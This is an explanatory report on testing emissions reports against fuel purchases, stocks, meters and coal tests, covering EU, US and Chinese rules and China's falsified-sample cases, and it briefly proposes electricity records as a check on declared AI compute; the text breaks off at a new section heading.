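# Fuel purchases and energy records as checks on reported emissions and declared AI compute

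## How a carbon balance tests an emissions report

A carbon balance compares the carbon that enters a site or country over a period, usually a year, with the carbon that leaves and the change in stock. Regulators and statisticians use it to calculate carbon dioxide emissions and to check figures reported by others. This works because most man-made carbon dioxide comes from burning fossil fuel, and most of the people who mine, ship, sell and buy that fuel record the quantities. Electricity records may offer a similar but looser test of the computing capacity that an AI company declares.

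### The two equations

Burning rearranges atoms without creating or destroying any. A carbon atom in a lump of coal normally combines with two oxygen atoms from the air and leaves the boiler as carbon dioxide. Otherwise it ends up in the ash, in soot on the flue walls, or in the stack gas as carbon monoxide or some other compound. Garg, Kainou and Pulles (2006) put the share of fuel carbon that oxidizes at 99 to 100 percent in *2006 IPCC Guidelines for National Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, the UN climate science panel's manual for countries compiling their emissions. The share is this high because unburned carbon is lost heat, which operators try to avoid. Carbon dioxide emissions therefore depend almost entirely on the carbon in the fuel and very little on the design of the boiler.

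To know the carbon, one first needs the amount of fuel burned. A plant can meter coal on its way into the boiler, or it can work the amount out from deliveries and the coal yard:

fuel burned = opening stock + deliveries − fuel sent out − closing stock

The European Commission, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018), prescribes this sum to plants in the EU's emissions trading system that rely on deliveries. The stock terms are there because a plant can burn coal it bought last year, or buy coal it will burn next year. The tonnes then become carbon dioxide:

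carbon dioxide = fuel burned × calorific value × carbon content × share oxidized × 44/12

Calorific value is the heat released by burning a unit of fuel, measured here in gigajoules (GJ) per tonne. Carbon content here means the amount of carbon per unit of that heat. The fraction 44/12 accounts for the oxygen that combines with carbon during burning. A carbon atom has a mass of 12 units and two oxygen atoms add 32, so 12 tonnes of carbon become 44 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Because of this added oxygen, a power plant emits more tonnes of carbon dioxide than it burns of coal.

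The calculation converts tonnes of coal to heat and then heat to carbon, because carbon per unit of heat varies less between coals than carbon per tonne. Ash and moisture vary a lot from one coal to the next, and they dilute the carbon and the heat together. For the bituminous coal that many power stations burn, Garg and colleagues give a default heat content of 25.8 GJ per tonne, with a 95 percent range from 19.9 to 30.5. Their default carbon content is 25.8 kg per GJ (the matching digits are a coincidence), with a range from 24.4 to 27.2, or about 5 percent either way. When the IPCC revised the manual's chapter *Stationary Combustion* (2019), it left the method and these factors unchanged.

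*CO2 Emissions from Stationary Combustion of Fossil Fuels*, Simmons's background paper for the same panel, uses an equation with one more term, for carbon that ends up in a product. A chemical plant that turns naphtha into plastic keeps most of the carbon out of the air, at least for some decades. The term is zero for a coal-fired power station.

### A worked example, and a report that does not fit

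For example, a coal-fired plant might start the year with 200,000 t of coal in its yard, receive 2,000,000 t, send none out and end the year with 150,000 t. Its coal yields 24 GJ per tonne and contains 0.0258 t of carbon per GJ, and all the carbon oxidizes.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coal burned | 200,000 + 2,000,000 − 0 − 150,000 | 2.05 million t |
| Heat released | 2.05 million t × 24 GJ/t | 49.2 million GJ |
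| Carbon in the coal | 49.2 million GJ × 0.0258 t/GJ | 1.27 million t |
| Carbon dioxide | 1.27 million t × 1 × 44/12 | 4.65 million t |

Suppose the operator reports 4.2 million t. The residual is the reported figure minus the figure calculated from an independent record. Here it is −0.45 million t, so the report is about 10 percent below the calculated figure. The gap is equivalent to some 200,000 t of coal, which the plant burns in about five weeks.

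Misreporting would produce that residual, but so would a number of duller things:

- The operator forgot the opening stock. Deliveries minus closing stock come to 1.85 million t of coal and 4.20 million t of carbon dioxide, so one missed line accounts for the entire gap.
- The coal was poorer than the calculation assumes. At 21.7 GJ per tonne the plant really would have emitted 4.2 million t, and 21.7 is an unremarkable value for bituminous coal.
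- Someone mixed up two kinds of calorific value. The gross value counts the heat that escapes up the stack in water vapor, while the net value leaves it out and is about 5 percent lower for coal. Carbon contents like the one above go with net values. If the 24 GJ was gross, half the residual disappears.
- The stock figures are off. Coal lies in heaps, and the EU rules let an operator estimate them from past data or audited accounts where direct measurement is infeasible or too expensive. To explain everything, though, the closing heap would have to hold 350,000 t instead of 150,000 t, and that is hard to overlook.
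- The books closed on different days. If the seller invoices 50,000 t in December and the plant unloads it in January, the coal counts as delivered but is missing from the closing heap, and the equation treats it as burned. That alone adds 2.4 percent to the calculated emissions.
- The plant sold some coal on, and the calculation wrongly left "fuel sent out" at zero.
- Carbon stayed in the ash. Simmons cites an older IPCC default of 98 percent oxidation for coal, which would explain about a fifth of the gap.
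- Some of the fuel was wood, or the plant captured some of its carbon dioxide for storage underground. Reporting rules often leave such carbon out of the plant's total, quite properly, while a calculation that treats every delivered tonne as coal going up the stack keeps it in.

Several small causes can also together explain most of a residual. Accounting for a gross value used in place of a net one and for 2 percent of unburned carbon shrinks a residual of −10 percent to about −3. An inspector who finds −10 percent therefore has good reason to ask for the heap surveys, the laboratory certificates and any resale contracts, but can't yet justify an allegation of fraud. The smallest residual that warrants such a request depends on the measurement error in each term.

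A residual near zero can also be misleading. If an operator deletes a tenth of the coal from its purchase ledger and then calculates its emissions from that ledger, the report and the fuel record will agree perfectly even though both omit that coal.

### Whose record it is

An inspector can check the report against an independent record, meaning a record of the same fuel that the reporter neither made nor can alter. For coal, there are usually several possible sources. The seller has invoices and a sales ledger, and the railway or shipping line has the weights on which it charged freight. If the coal crossed a border, the customs service probably has a figure too, because, as Simmons notes, it collects them when controlling and taxing traded fuels. A tax office may have a record of the purchase as both the seller's income and the buyer's cost. The national statistical office gathers figures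 on deliveries, mostly from the companies that supply the fuel. The plant's own delivery tickets, stock surveys and proofs of payment are useful to an inspector but aren't independent.

The seller's record is valuable largely because the buyer and seller have opposing financial interests in the weight. A seller who records too few tonnes doesn't get paid for the rest, and a buyer who accepts too many pays for coal that never arrived. They agree on the weight to settle the payment, without carbon in mind. This safeguard fails if a power company owns the mine, because it can write any weight on an invoice to itself. The European Commission therefore accepts invoices as a source only where the trade partners are independent of each other.

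Records that seem independent can share a source. Simmons points out that statisticians usually get delivery figures from suppliers, but that certain large energy industries and big consumers report their consumption directly. The figure for a power station's coal use in the national statistics may therefore come from the station itself. Comparing it with the station's emissions report would catch an arithmetic error or an operator who gave two agencies different figures, but not an operator who gave both the same false figure.

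The other weak point is coverage, because one seller's ledger doesn't record coal bought from another. To rule out undeclared fuel, an inspector needs the books of every plausible supplier, or a record from an office, such as customs, that all the fuel had to pass through.

A carbon balance can test a report only if the plant files one, and plants do so mainly where a law requires it. In an emissions trading system, a plant must hand in an allowance for each tonne it emitted, so the regulator needs a yearly emissions figure. ICAP (2026), a partnership of governments that run or plan such systems, counted 41 in force, covering 26 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions, with new national ones in Japan, India and Vietnam. The World Bank, in *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), counted 87 carbon-pricing policies of all kinds and put the average price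 at nearly $21 a tonne. At that price, the example plant's missing 0.45 million t would be worth about $9.5 million a year to its operator. Other programs collect reports without charging for emissions. The US program covers over 8,000 facilities, according to the National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026). It applies to large emitters and to companies that supply fuel in large amounts, according to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller's *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline* (2026), so the regulator receives reports on much of the same carbon from both the companies that sell the fuel and those that burn it. The program may not last, because the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed in September 2025 to end reporting for 46 categories of source, according to its *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse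 Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). It had still not decided in October 2026, when the EPA (2026) moved the deadline for 2025 reports to March 2027.

### Emissions that a fuel balance cannot test

A carbon balance works much less well for methane, the main component of natural gas, than for carbon dioxide from fuel. Much of the methane escapes at mines and wells, and Simmons notes that these losses usually happen before anyone measures production. Gas lost this way never enters the energy statistics, so there is no record to compare with the emissions report.

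A methane leak barely shows up in a carbon account, even if it happens downstream of the meter. Suppose a plant buys 1,000 t of methane, leaks 20 t and burns the rest. Burning all of it would have produced 2,750 t of carbon dioxide, and the plant truthfully reports 2,695 t. The residual is −2 percent, which an inspector could easily attribute to error in the gas meter. But countries reporting under the Paris Agreement count a tonne of methane as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the leak is equivalent to 560 t of carbon dioxide, about a fifth of the plant's emissions from burning.

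The methane and nitrous oxide that form inside a boiler or engine are also hard to check against fuel records. Garg and colleagues explain that both depend strongly on the technology and how the operator runs it, and vary between installations and over time. Two plants could burn identical coal and emit quite different amounts of these gases. The fuel's nitrogen content doesn't even limit emissions of nitrogen oxides, because some of the nitrogen comes from the air.

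Carbon dioxide can also come from materials other than fuel. A cement kiln releases it from limestone, and a balance that covers only the kiln's coal will miss it. This gap is easy to close by extending the balance to every carbon-bearing material that enters or leaves, as the EU rules allow.

Fuel records give only an upper bound on sulfur dioxide emissions. Sulfur atoms survive combustion just as carbon atoms do, and a tonne of sulfur makes two tonnes of sulfur dioxide. If the example plant's coal were 1 percent sulfur, the year's coal would contain 20,500 t of sulfur, enough to make 41,000 t of the gas. But power plants can filter sulfur dioxide out of the stack gas, and a filter that catches 95 percent would let only about 2,000 t through. The coal invoices are the same whether or not the filter is running, so they can refute only a report above 41,000 t, which no operator has a reason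 to file. Checking a lower figure requires a record of what the filter caught or measurements from an instrument in the stack. The GHG Management Institute's course page *Basic Emission Processes* describes the same dependence on control equipment for several other gases.

This problem rarely affects carbon dioxide, mainly because hardly any power plants capture it. At a plant that does, the fuel balance also gives only an upper bound on emissions until someone produces a record of the carbon dioxide shipped away.

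### Electricity as a possible counterpart

Electricity records could provide a similar check on AI, because the chips that train and run AI models need electricity, large clusters of them use a lot of it, and the utility that sells it usually has its own meter readings and bills. Much like the coal seller, the utility is an outside party with a commercial reason to measure correctly. If a company declares a certain amount of computing capacity, or "compute", one can check whether its power use fits. A tonne of coal of known quality holds a fixed amount of carbon, but no law of nature fixes how much computation a chip gets out of a kilowatt-hour, so converting between electricity and compute is the weakest step in this check.

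## Checking facility reports against fuel invoices, meters and stocks

A plant's carbon balance depends on the operator's fuel measurements, and how the operator makes them determines which outside records can reveal a mistake. If the operator weighs coal on its own conveyor, the seller's invoice is an independent check, but if it copies the tonnage from the invoice, comparing the two will reveal little more than copying errors.

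### How a European plant measures its fuel

In the EU's emissions trading system, the operator writes a monitoring plan that describes every meter, scale and calculation it will use, and a government office called the competent authority approves the plan. After each year, the operator prepares an emissions report. The operator hires an accredited auditor, called a verifier, to check the report before it goes to the competent authority.

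Under Article 27 of the European Commission's Monitoring and Reporting Regulation (Regulation 2018/2066), an operator can determine its activity data, the amount of fuel it used, in two ways. It can meter the fuel continually at the process that burns it, for example with a scale under the coal conveyor, or calculate the amount from deliveries and stock changes, as in the earlier worked example. At a gas plant without a tank, the two methods are nearly equivalent because the gas burns moments after it passes the meter.

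Ship deliveries and stockpile surveys don't always line up with the calendar year. If measuring a full calendar year isn't feasible, the operator may end the reporting year on the next most suitable day, provided it records the deviation and accounts for it consistently the following year. Otherwise, a shipload that arrives between the end of one reporting period and the start of the next could be left out of both.

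The European Commission sorts the accuracy of the fuel quantity into four tiers. Each sets a maximum uncertainty for the whole year, at 95 percent confidence, and covers both random and systematic error. For the coal plant in the earlier example, which burned 2.05 million t, the limits work out as follows:

| Tier | Maximum uncertainty | Coal | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±7.5% | 154,000 t | 349,000 t |
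| 2 | ±5% | 103,000 t | 233,000 t |
| 3 | ±2.5% | 51,000 t | 116,000 t |
| 4 | ±1.5% | 31,000 t | 70,000 t |

The example plant emits far more than 500,000 t a year, the threshold for the largest category of installation, so it has to meet tier 4. The competent authority can accept tier 3 if the operator shows that tier 4 is technically infeasible or unreasonably expensive. Smaller plants can drop two tiers on the same grounds. For very small fuel streams, such as diesel for an emergency generator, a cautious estimate is enough.

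Coal heaps make tier 4 hard to reach. The operator must count the uncertainty of stock changes if its storage can hold at least 5 percent of a year's fuel. That is about 100,000 t here, and this plant's yard held twice as much. If the operator knows its 2 million t of deliveries to within 1 percent and each heap to within 10 percent, the errors are 20,000 t on deliveries, 20,000 t on the opening heap and 15,000 t on the closing heap. If these errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 32,000 t. This is 1.6 percent of the coal burned, so the plant narrowly misses tier 4.

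The errors in the two stock measurements may not be independent, though. A surveyor measures a heap's volume and multiplies it by an assumed density. If the density is wrong, it is probably wrong in the same direction both years, so most of the error cancels when one stock is subtracted from the other. Ten percent of the 50,000 t change in stock is only 5,000 t, which reduces the total uncertainty to 1.0 percent, and the plant passes.

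### When the seller's scale replaces the plant's own

By default, the operator uses instruments under its own control. At least once a year, and after every calibration, it must add a safety margin to the calibration results to account for the instrument's operating conditions, then compare the adjusted results with the limit for its tier.

Under Article 29, the European Commission requires an operator to use an outside measurement, such as the gas company's meter, instead of its own if this allows at least as high a tier, gives more reliable results and leaves less room for undetected errors. The operator can then read the instrument directly or, if the buyer and seller are independent of each other, take the amounts from invoices. Weights-and-measures law limits the error of a scale or meter used in trade, and the operator may use that legal limit as its uncertainty without further proof.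 If the legal limit is looser than the tier requires, the operator must get evidence of the instrument's accuracy from the trade partner responsible for it.

The rule probably makes reports more accurate, but it means that the invoice, the best independent record, can no longer serve as an independent check on them. Suppose the gas company's meter reads 3 percent low. The invoice and the operator's report will both be 3 percent low, so comparing them won't reveal the error. The gas company has a strong reason to find the fault because it is losing 3 percent of its revenue from the plant, but the plant has no such reason. A second meter at the burner, even one that isn't accurate enough for the report, would again give an inspector something independent to compare with the invoice.

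For commercially traded fuels, the European Commission accepts, at one tier, the calorific value in the supplier's purchasing records if the supplier derived it by recognized standards. A single document can then supply both the tonnes of fuel and the heat per tonne, and an error in either directly affects the reported emissions.

For biogas, purchase records can justify reporting lower fossil emissions than the gas meter implies. Biogas producers feed the same pipelines as suppliers of fossil gas, and a plant cannot control which of the two it receives. The Commission therefore normally bars operators from determining the biogas share of grid gas by analysis and lets them claim biogas using purchase records. Nobody else may claim the same quantity, and the producer must be on the same grid. A plant that burns 100,000 GJ of grid gas and holds valid records for 30,000 GJ of biogas reports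 fossil emissions for only 70,000 GJ. A balance based on the gas meter would show a residual of −30 percent, even though the report follows the rules. To test the claim, an inspector needs a register of biogas sales, which would show whether someone sold the same gas twice.

### What the verifier and the authority compare

Errors can enter a report even when the meter was read correctly. In its guidance for plants, *The Monitoring and Reporting Regulation* (2025), the European Commission tells operators to expect mistakes wherever people or computer systems handle the data. The operator has to trace each figure from the instrument to the report, rate the risk of a misstatement at every step, and add controls where the risk is too high. For example, it could have a second person check each entry, or it could search its spreadsheets for duplicates and gaps. In the guidance's sample procedure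 for a plant that burns waste, gate staff report every delivery, and the shift manager checks the type of waste and logs the mass from the delivery note.

A verifier can follow such a chain backward, from the annual total to the log, then to the delivery notes, the invoices and the payments. This catches deliveries entered twice, mistyped weights and invoices that nobody paid, but not deliveries that never got into the log. To find those, the verifier has to start with the seller's ledger or the railway's list of trains and look for each delivery in the plant's log.

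Stock figures can also be checked across years, because this year's opening coal stock must equal last year's closing stock. Misstating stocks is therefore a poor way to hide emissions. An operator who overstates the closing stock by 200,000 t lowers this year's reported emissions by about 10 percent, but next year must either report burning coal that doesn't exist or keep it on the books. To repeat the reduction, the operator must add another 200,000 t every year. After five years, the books would show a million tonnes of coal that was visibly missing from the yard.

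A power plant's electricity sales provide a rougher check, which works even if every fuel record comes from the same faulty meter. If the example plant turns 38 percent of its coal's heat into electricity, it sells about 5.2 million megawatt-hours a year. The buyer pays for that electricity, so it has its own interest in an accurate reading. If the operator hides a tenth of the coal, the plant's apparent efficiency rises to 42 percent, and a verifier would want to know whether a change such as a new turbine explains the increase.

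The verifier looks for material misstatements rather than every error. The EU's companion regulation on verification sets the threshold for these at 2 percent of emissions for the largest plants and 5 percent for the others. For the example plant, 2 percent is 93,000 t of carbon dioxide, or about 41,000 t of coal. The verifier can still pass a report with errors below the threshold, although the operator should correct any that are found. The European Commission acknowledges that even above the threshold, verification gives reasonable assurance, not certainty.

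The competent authority sees the monitoring plan, the operator's uncertainty assessment (and, except for small emitters, its risk assessment), the annual report and the verifier's findings. It can compare the plant's data with earlier years and with similar plants. It also has no commercial tie to the operator, whereas the verifier is paid by the operator. It is harder to judge how well these checks work, because a clean verification report looks the same whether the operator made no mistake or the verifier missed one.

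### Faults that leave a recognizable trace

Ordinary bookkeeping errors often have a characteristic size, which helps an inspector guess the cause before asking for documents. The percentages below compare reported emissions with the correct figures.

| Fault | Effect on the report | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A 60,000 t shipload missing from the example plant's log | −2.9% | The seller's ledger or the ship's papers |
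| US short tons entered as metric tonnes | +10% | The unit on the weight ticket |
| Gas volume at 15 °C entered as volume at 0 °C | +5.5% | The reference temperature on the invoice |
| Gross heat of natural gas multiplied by a factor meant for net heat | +11% | The calorific value certificate |
| Closing heap overstated by 50,000 t | −2.4%, reversed the next year | A survey of the heap |
| 50,000 t of resold coal still counted as burned | +2.4% | The buyer's receipt |
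| Seller's meter 3% low, and the report copied from the invoice | −3%, with no residual | A second meter, or the electricity sold |

The timing of a discrepancy also helps identify its cause. A unit error usually shifts every month by the same percentage, while a missing shipload leaves a gap in one month. Several of these faults raise reported emissions, so the operator buys more allowances than it needs. Such faults are unlikely to be fraud, and an inspector who only looks for understatement will miss them.

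Claimed resales need more careful checking because an operator could invent one. A false invoice for the resale of 100,000 t of coal would cut the example plant's calculated emissions by almost 5 percent, and the original seller's ledger would still match the plant's purchases. The only way to detect the fraud would be to check the supposed buyer's records or the rail freight records.

Gross and net heat are easiest to confuse when the fuel is natural gas. The two differ by about 10 percent for gas, roughly twice the gap for coal. Gas companies commonly bill for gross heat, while EU operators must calculate emissions with net heat. A clerk who copies the energy figure from the gas bill into the emissions formula has therefore probably overstated the plant's emissions, even though the billed figure is a correct measure of gross heat.

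### Fuel suppliers and the tax office

The EU's planned second emissions trading system, ETS2, covers fuel for road transport, heating and some smaller industry. It requires the companies that sell the fuel to report the emissions it will cause and surrender matching allowances, as The Brussels Times explains in *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch*. Regulators therefore don't have to check fuel invoices for every car and boiler in Europe, which would be impossible.

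Fuel suppliers already measure their fuel for tax. Excise duty on motor fuel is generally due when the fuel leaves a refinery or tax warehouse for the market, and ETS2 counts the fuel at the same point. The European Commission requires a supplier to include its excise number in its monitoring plan. Where the carbon and tax requirements overlap, the plan must also explain how they are linked and include a diagram of the measurement methods used for tax. The four accuracy limits are the same as those for power plants.

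The quantity in the carbon report comes from the excise return, which a regulator can also use to check the report. But a supplier can give both offices the same false figure, and underreporting lowers both its fuel duty and its carbon costs. The reliability of the check therefore depends on how well the tax office inspects suppliers.

Excise checks are probably stricter for some fuels than for others, because the tax at stake differs so much. The EU's 2003 energy tax directive set a minimum duty of €330 per 1,000 liters of road diesel from 2010, or about €125 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The minimum for heating oil was €21 per 1,000 liters, or about €8 per tonne. The EU plans to release extra ETS2 allowances if their price passes €45 a tonne (in 2020 prices). Tax inspectors therefore had good reason to look for undeclared diesel long before ETS2. In a country that charges only the minimum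 duty on heating oil, the carbon price could become the main reason to hide sales, and the excise records may not have had much scrutiny.

The tax return also contains little information about who burned the fuel. A supplier multiplies its sales by a "scope factor", the share that goes to the sectors ETS2 covers. If a depot sells 100,000 t of diesel and 15,000 t goes to farms, which are outside ETS2 unless a country adds them, the scope factor is 0.85. If the supplier claims 0.75 instead, its reported emissions fall by 12 percent, but its excise return stays the same. To catch this, the regulator needs records from the customers, or a tax regime that already separates farm diesel from road diesel.

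The regulator will have such records for sales to large factories. These plants already pay for their emissions in the older system, so their suppliers don't need ETS2 allowances for the same fuel. To prevent double counting, the European Commission now requires these plants to report the fuel they acquire and its suppliers. The two parties have opposing interests, because the supplier wants to deduct as much fuel as possible and the plant wants its fuel use to look small. If a supplier deducts 40,000 t and the plant reports buying 30,000 t, the difference needs explaining. This comparison is a better test than the excise return, but it covers only the fuel that goes to those plants.

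Suppliers have had to monitor and report since January 1, 2025, but don't have to pay yet, according to *EU Emissions Trading System 2* (updated October 2026) by the Climate Secretariat, the office that serves Ireland's climate advisory council. The EU has already delayed the start date by a year, to January 1, 2028, and suppliers would surrender their first allowances by May 31, 2029, according to The Rio Times' *Why the EU Fuel Carbon Market Faces a Delay Fight* (2026). In late November 2026, the prime ministers of Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia asked the Commission to wait until 2030. Eight other governments opposed any further delay, according to Euronews' *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market* (2026). As of December 3, the 2028 date had not changed.

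The years without payment, 2025 to 2027, could be useful for checking because a supplier has little to gain from understating its sales for that period. If its declared fuel then drops sharply in 2028 while its competitors' figures barely move, the regulator has a reason to look closer. The drop would be weak evidence on its own, because the supplier may have lost customers.

### The US program

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program works without a private verifier. Companies certify their own reports, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks them. It has four calculation tiers for burning fuel, but these are methods, whereas the EU's tiers for fuel quantity are limits on error:

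- Tier 1 multiplies the fuel in the company's records by a default heat content and a default emission factor.
- Tier 2 replaces the default heat content with a measured one.
- Tier 3 uses the measured carbon content of the fuel.
- Tier 4 uses a continuous monitor in the smokestack.

Large units and units that burn solid fuel generally have to use the stricter methods. EPA accepts the supplier's bills as company records, so a Tier 1 report may be just the fuel quantity on a bill multiplied by two constants. Checking the report against the same bill would only test the multiplication. The US emission factors are based on gross heating value, so a company that uses the US factor for natural gas in a European calculation based on net heating value will understate its emissions by about 10 percent.

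EPA's reporting software flags missing entries and values outside the expected range, and the agency also compares reports with earlier years and with similar facilities. If EPA finds a substantive error, the company generally has 45 days to correct the report or explain why it is right. These checks are good at catching a misplaced decimal point or a wrong unit, but poor at catching a plant that leaves out the same tenth of its fuel every year, because its figures look consistent. For some manufacturers, the software checks the arithmetic but EPA doesn't keep the fuel quantity, which stays with the company because competitors could use it to estimate production.

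Fuel suppliers that report to EPA face the same general threshold as emitters, 25,000 t of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, according to J. J. Keller. A supplier calculates its figure as if customers burned everything it sold. Comparing the suppliers' total with the emitters' total is a weak check, because the suppliers' total includes the gasoline in people's cars and the gas in their stoves, which no facility reports. A plant could hide a million tonnes without noticeably changing the difference between the totals.

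Matching individual customers works better, and for gas it is partly possible. A local gas distributor has to report its deliveries to each customer that takes at least 460 million cubic feet a year, enough to produce about 25,000 t of carbon dioxide. EPA can compare that figure with the customer's own report, but it can't do this for plants that buy from an interstate pipeline. It also can't do this for coal, the fuel with the most carbon per unit of heat, because it left coal suppliers out when it set up the US program in 2009. A check on a coal plant therefore has to draw on other records.

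### The program's legal status, and what repeal would remove

Reporting was still compulsory in early November 2026, when the National Law Review described EPA's plan to end most of the program as undecided. EPA had received over 50,000 comments on the proposal, and its administrator, Lee Zeldin, had reportedly indicated in October that the agency hadn't settled the scope of a final rule. Two environmental groups sued on October 22 over the latest delay to the reporting deadline. The postponed 2025 reports are due on March 10, 2027, three weeks before the 2026 reports. At the end of 2026, facilities still had to report for 2025, but the newest full year of data available for cross-checking was 2024.

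If EPA adopts the rule as proposed, only parts of the oil and gas industry would remain in the program, and they wouldn't have to report until 2034. Repeal would end reporting by both plants and their fuel suppliers. An inspector with legal powers could still demand a plant's gas bills, but there would be no federal emissions report to compare them with, and nobody would routinely collect suppliers' figures in the same format. The national emissions inventory would also lose a source of data, since EPA used the facility reports to compile it, according to E&E News' *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*.

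States could fill some of the gap. California amended its own reporting rule in September 2026, and Washington State will lower its reporting threshold for electric power companies from 10,000 t to zero, starting with 2027. Other states depend more on the federal government. Colorado had relied on EPA's software, which the agency said wasn't ready for 2025 data, and had to make its own workbooks and forms to keep its October deadline, the National Law Review reports. New York also has a reporting rule but won't enforce its first deadline until the end of 2027. State regulators also have fewer records to compare. If a plant buys fuel from a seller in a state without a reporting rule, its regulator may see only the plant's record of the sale.

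## Checking the carbon content of the fuel

Invoices and excise returns show how many tonnes of fuel a plant bought. For coal, they usually show the heat content as well, because power companies pay more for coal that gives more heat per tonne. But hardly anyone pays for coal by its carbon content. The operator needs that figure only for its emissions report, so no trading partner loses money if it is wrong.

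Suppose the example coal plant states a carbon content of 23.2 kg per GJ when the true value is 25.8, an understatement of 10 percent. Its calculated emissions fall from 4.65 to 4.19 million t. The tonnes still match the seller's ledger, the heat still matches the invoice, and the opening and closing stocks still add up. Comparing the coal's heat with the electricity sold doesn't reveal the error either, because neither figure depends on carbon content.

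The heat content on the invoices limits how far an operator can understate emissions. The IPCC manual's 95 percent range for bituminous coal is 24.4 to 27.2 kg of carbon per GJ, so the plant's 49.2 million GJ should produce between 4.40 and 4.91 million t of carbon dioxide. A report of 4.19 million t is outside that range, and an inspector could question it without testing any coal. But if the coal contained 27.2 kg per GJ and the operator stated 24.4, the report would be 0.5 million t too low but still within the range, and someone would have to test the coal to catch the error.

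### How a laboratory measures the carbon in coal

A laboratory measures the coal's carbon content by burning roughly a gram of it, so most of the work goes into making that gram representative of the 170,000 t or so that the example plant burns each month. Stones, dust and large lumps separate as coal falls, so a shovelful from the top of a heap can differ a lot from the rest. A better method is to pass a mechanical cutter through the stream of coal at the end of a conveyor at regular intervals and combine what it collects.

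Staff then crush, mix and divide the coal repeatedly until they have a small jar of fine powder. They test part of the sample for moisture early, because coal dries as they handle it. For a monthly test, they combine portions of the daily samples in proportion to the coal burned each day. If they store a duplicate sample, someone else can repeat the test later.

The laboratory burns some of the powder in oxygen and measures the carbon dioxide to find the carbon content. It burns another portion in a sealed steel vessel surrounded by water and uses the rise in the water's temperature to calculate the heat released.

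The last step is to correct for moisture, since the powder is drier than the coal on the conveyor. If the powder is 66 percent carbon and 2 percent water, and the coal on the conveyor is 8 percent water, the carbon content of the coal as burned is 66 × 92/98, or 62 percent. Someone who enters 14 percent water instead of 8 gets 58 percent. That lowers the calculated emissions by 6.5 percent, even though the laboratory measured the carbon correctly.

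### Why the default value matters

A plant that doesn't test its coal uses a default value that the regulator prescribes. This value can be too high or too low. *Development of a country-specific CO2 emission factor for domestic anthracite in Korea* reports measurements of Korean anthracite, a hard coal, from 2007 to 2009. The measured emission factor was about 13 percent above the IPCC default. Korea used 3.3 million t of this coal in 2009, which gives 6.98 million t of carbon dioxide with the measured factor and 6.15 million t with the default.

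Even a default that is right on average leads to underreported emissions if operators can choose whether to use it. Suppose two plants burn coal with the same total heat content, but one plant's coal has 27.2 kg of carbon per GJ and the other's has 24.4. If the default is 25.8, the first plant will use it and the second will pay for a test. Both follow the rules, but their combined reported emissions are 2.7 percent too low.

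A regulator can avoid this by setting the default so high that almost every plant gains from testing. China's national carbon market, which opened in July 2021 and at first covered only power companies, had such a default of 33.56 kg of carbon per GJ. *New dynamics of energy use and CO2 emissions in China (2018)* uses an average of 26.59 for Chinese coal, based on sampling. The default was even higher than the value for pure carbon, about 30.5 kg per GJ. It may have come from a figure for another fuel, since *An emissions-socioeconomic inventory of Chinese cities* lists 33.56 as an official Chinese value for briquettes, which are blocks of pressed coal dust, and 26.37 for raw coal.

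On June 8, 2022, the environment ministry cut the default by 8.1 percent to 30.85 kg per GJ, according to S&P Global's *China carbon market still needs to enhance top-level design, roadmap* (2022). For the example plant, the different values would have these effects:

| Carbon content used | Carbon per GJ | Carbon dioxide | Difference from the true figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understated value | 23.2 kg | 4.19 million t | −0.47 million t |
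| True value | 25.8 kg | 4.65 million t | none |
| China's default from June 2022 | 30.85 kg | 5.57 million t | +0.91 million t |
| China's earlier default | 33.56 kg | 6.05 million t | +1.40 million t |

Under the earlier default, a plant that burned the same amount of coal every month and missed one month's test would have had to report about 117,000 t of carbon dioxide that it never emitted. Missing tests were hard to fix because the market required plants to account in 2021 for their emissions in 2019 and 2020, when they had already burned the coal. A plant that hadn't kept samples could accept the default or fake a test.

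S&P Global reports that SinoCarbon, a Chinese carbon consultancy, blamed the high default for the falsification that followed. The ministry had accused SinoCarbon and other firms of poor verification, so SinoCarbon had some reason to blame the rules. Still, the numbers support its explanation, because either an honest test or a convincing fake would have cut the example plant's reported emissions by 23 percent.

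### The falsified samples in China

The first case became public in July 2021, the month the market opened. Reports showed that the consultancy Zhongtan Nengtou had falsified emissions data and helped large emitters manipulate theirs, according to Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation*. The ministry responded by paying closer attention to data quality. From October to December 2021, it sent out 31 inspection teams, which took and tested coal samples and checked the companies' data and forms, according to Dialogue Earth's *Environment ministry slams companies for falsified emissions data*.

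On March 14, 2022, the ministry published its findings on four firms. S&P Global (2022) summarized the notice in detail:

- Zhongtan Nengtou forged coal test reports. It knew that some plants hadn't kept their monthly samples from 2019 and 2020, and advised them to prepare fake ones. Its contracts promised to turn a plant's losses on emission allowances into profits.
- Liaoning Dongmei, a testing laboratory, received samples from plants in batches but issued carbon reports with false dates, as if it had tested the coal every month. It changed both the sampling dates and the test dates.
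- SinoCarbon checked plants' reports as a verifier, but the people who signed its verification reports hadn't done the work. The ministry said that it ignored obvious problems, including fraudulent tests.
- Qingdao Xinuo, another verifier, mainly walked around the sites and took pictures. Where original coal test records were missing, it wrote that it had checked them.

SinoCarbon said that COVID-19 quarantine rules had disrupted its work and that companies had deceived it with false documents. The other three firms didn't respond to S&P Global's queries. Reuters corrected its article *China slams firms for falsifying carbon data* (2022) to make clear that the accusations differed from firm to firm.

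The verifiers should have caught the false reports. A proper visit would have included asking for the stored coal, the laboratory's log of samples received and the original test records. In China, the provincial environment authority hires the verifiers, whereas in the EU the plant does, but this separation from the plant wasn't enough to make them careful.

The ministry's inspectors had an advantage because they could test coal themselves. But a sample from late 2021 is weak evidence about coal burned in 2019, so they probably relied more on documents for the earlier years. Some projects had several sets of production and coal test reports with different values, and Dialogue Earth reports that some of the forms were photoshopped. Zhongtan Nengtou's reports also contained false figures for coal burned, heat supplied and electricity purchased. Fuel invoices and utility bills could have exposed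 some of these false figures, but not a false carbon test.

### Monthly records and a test of consistency

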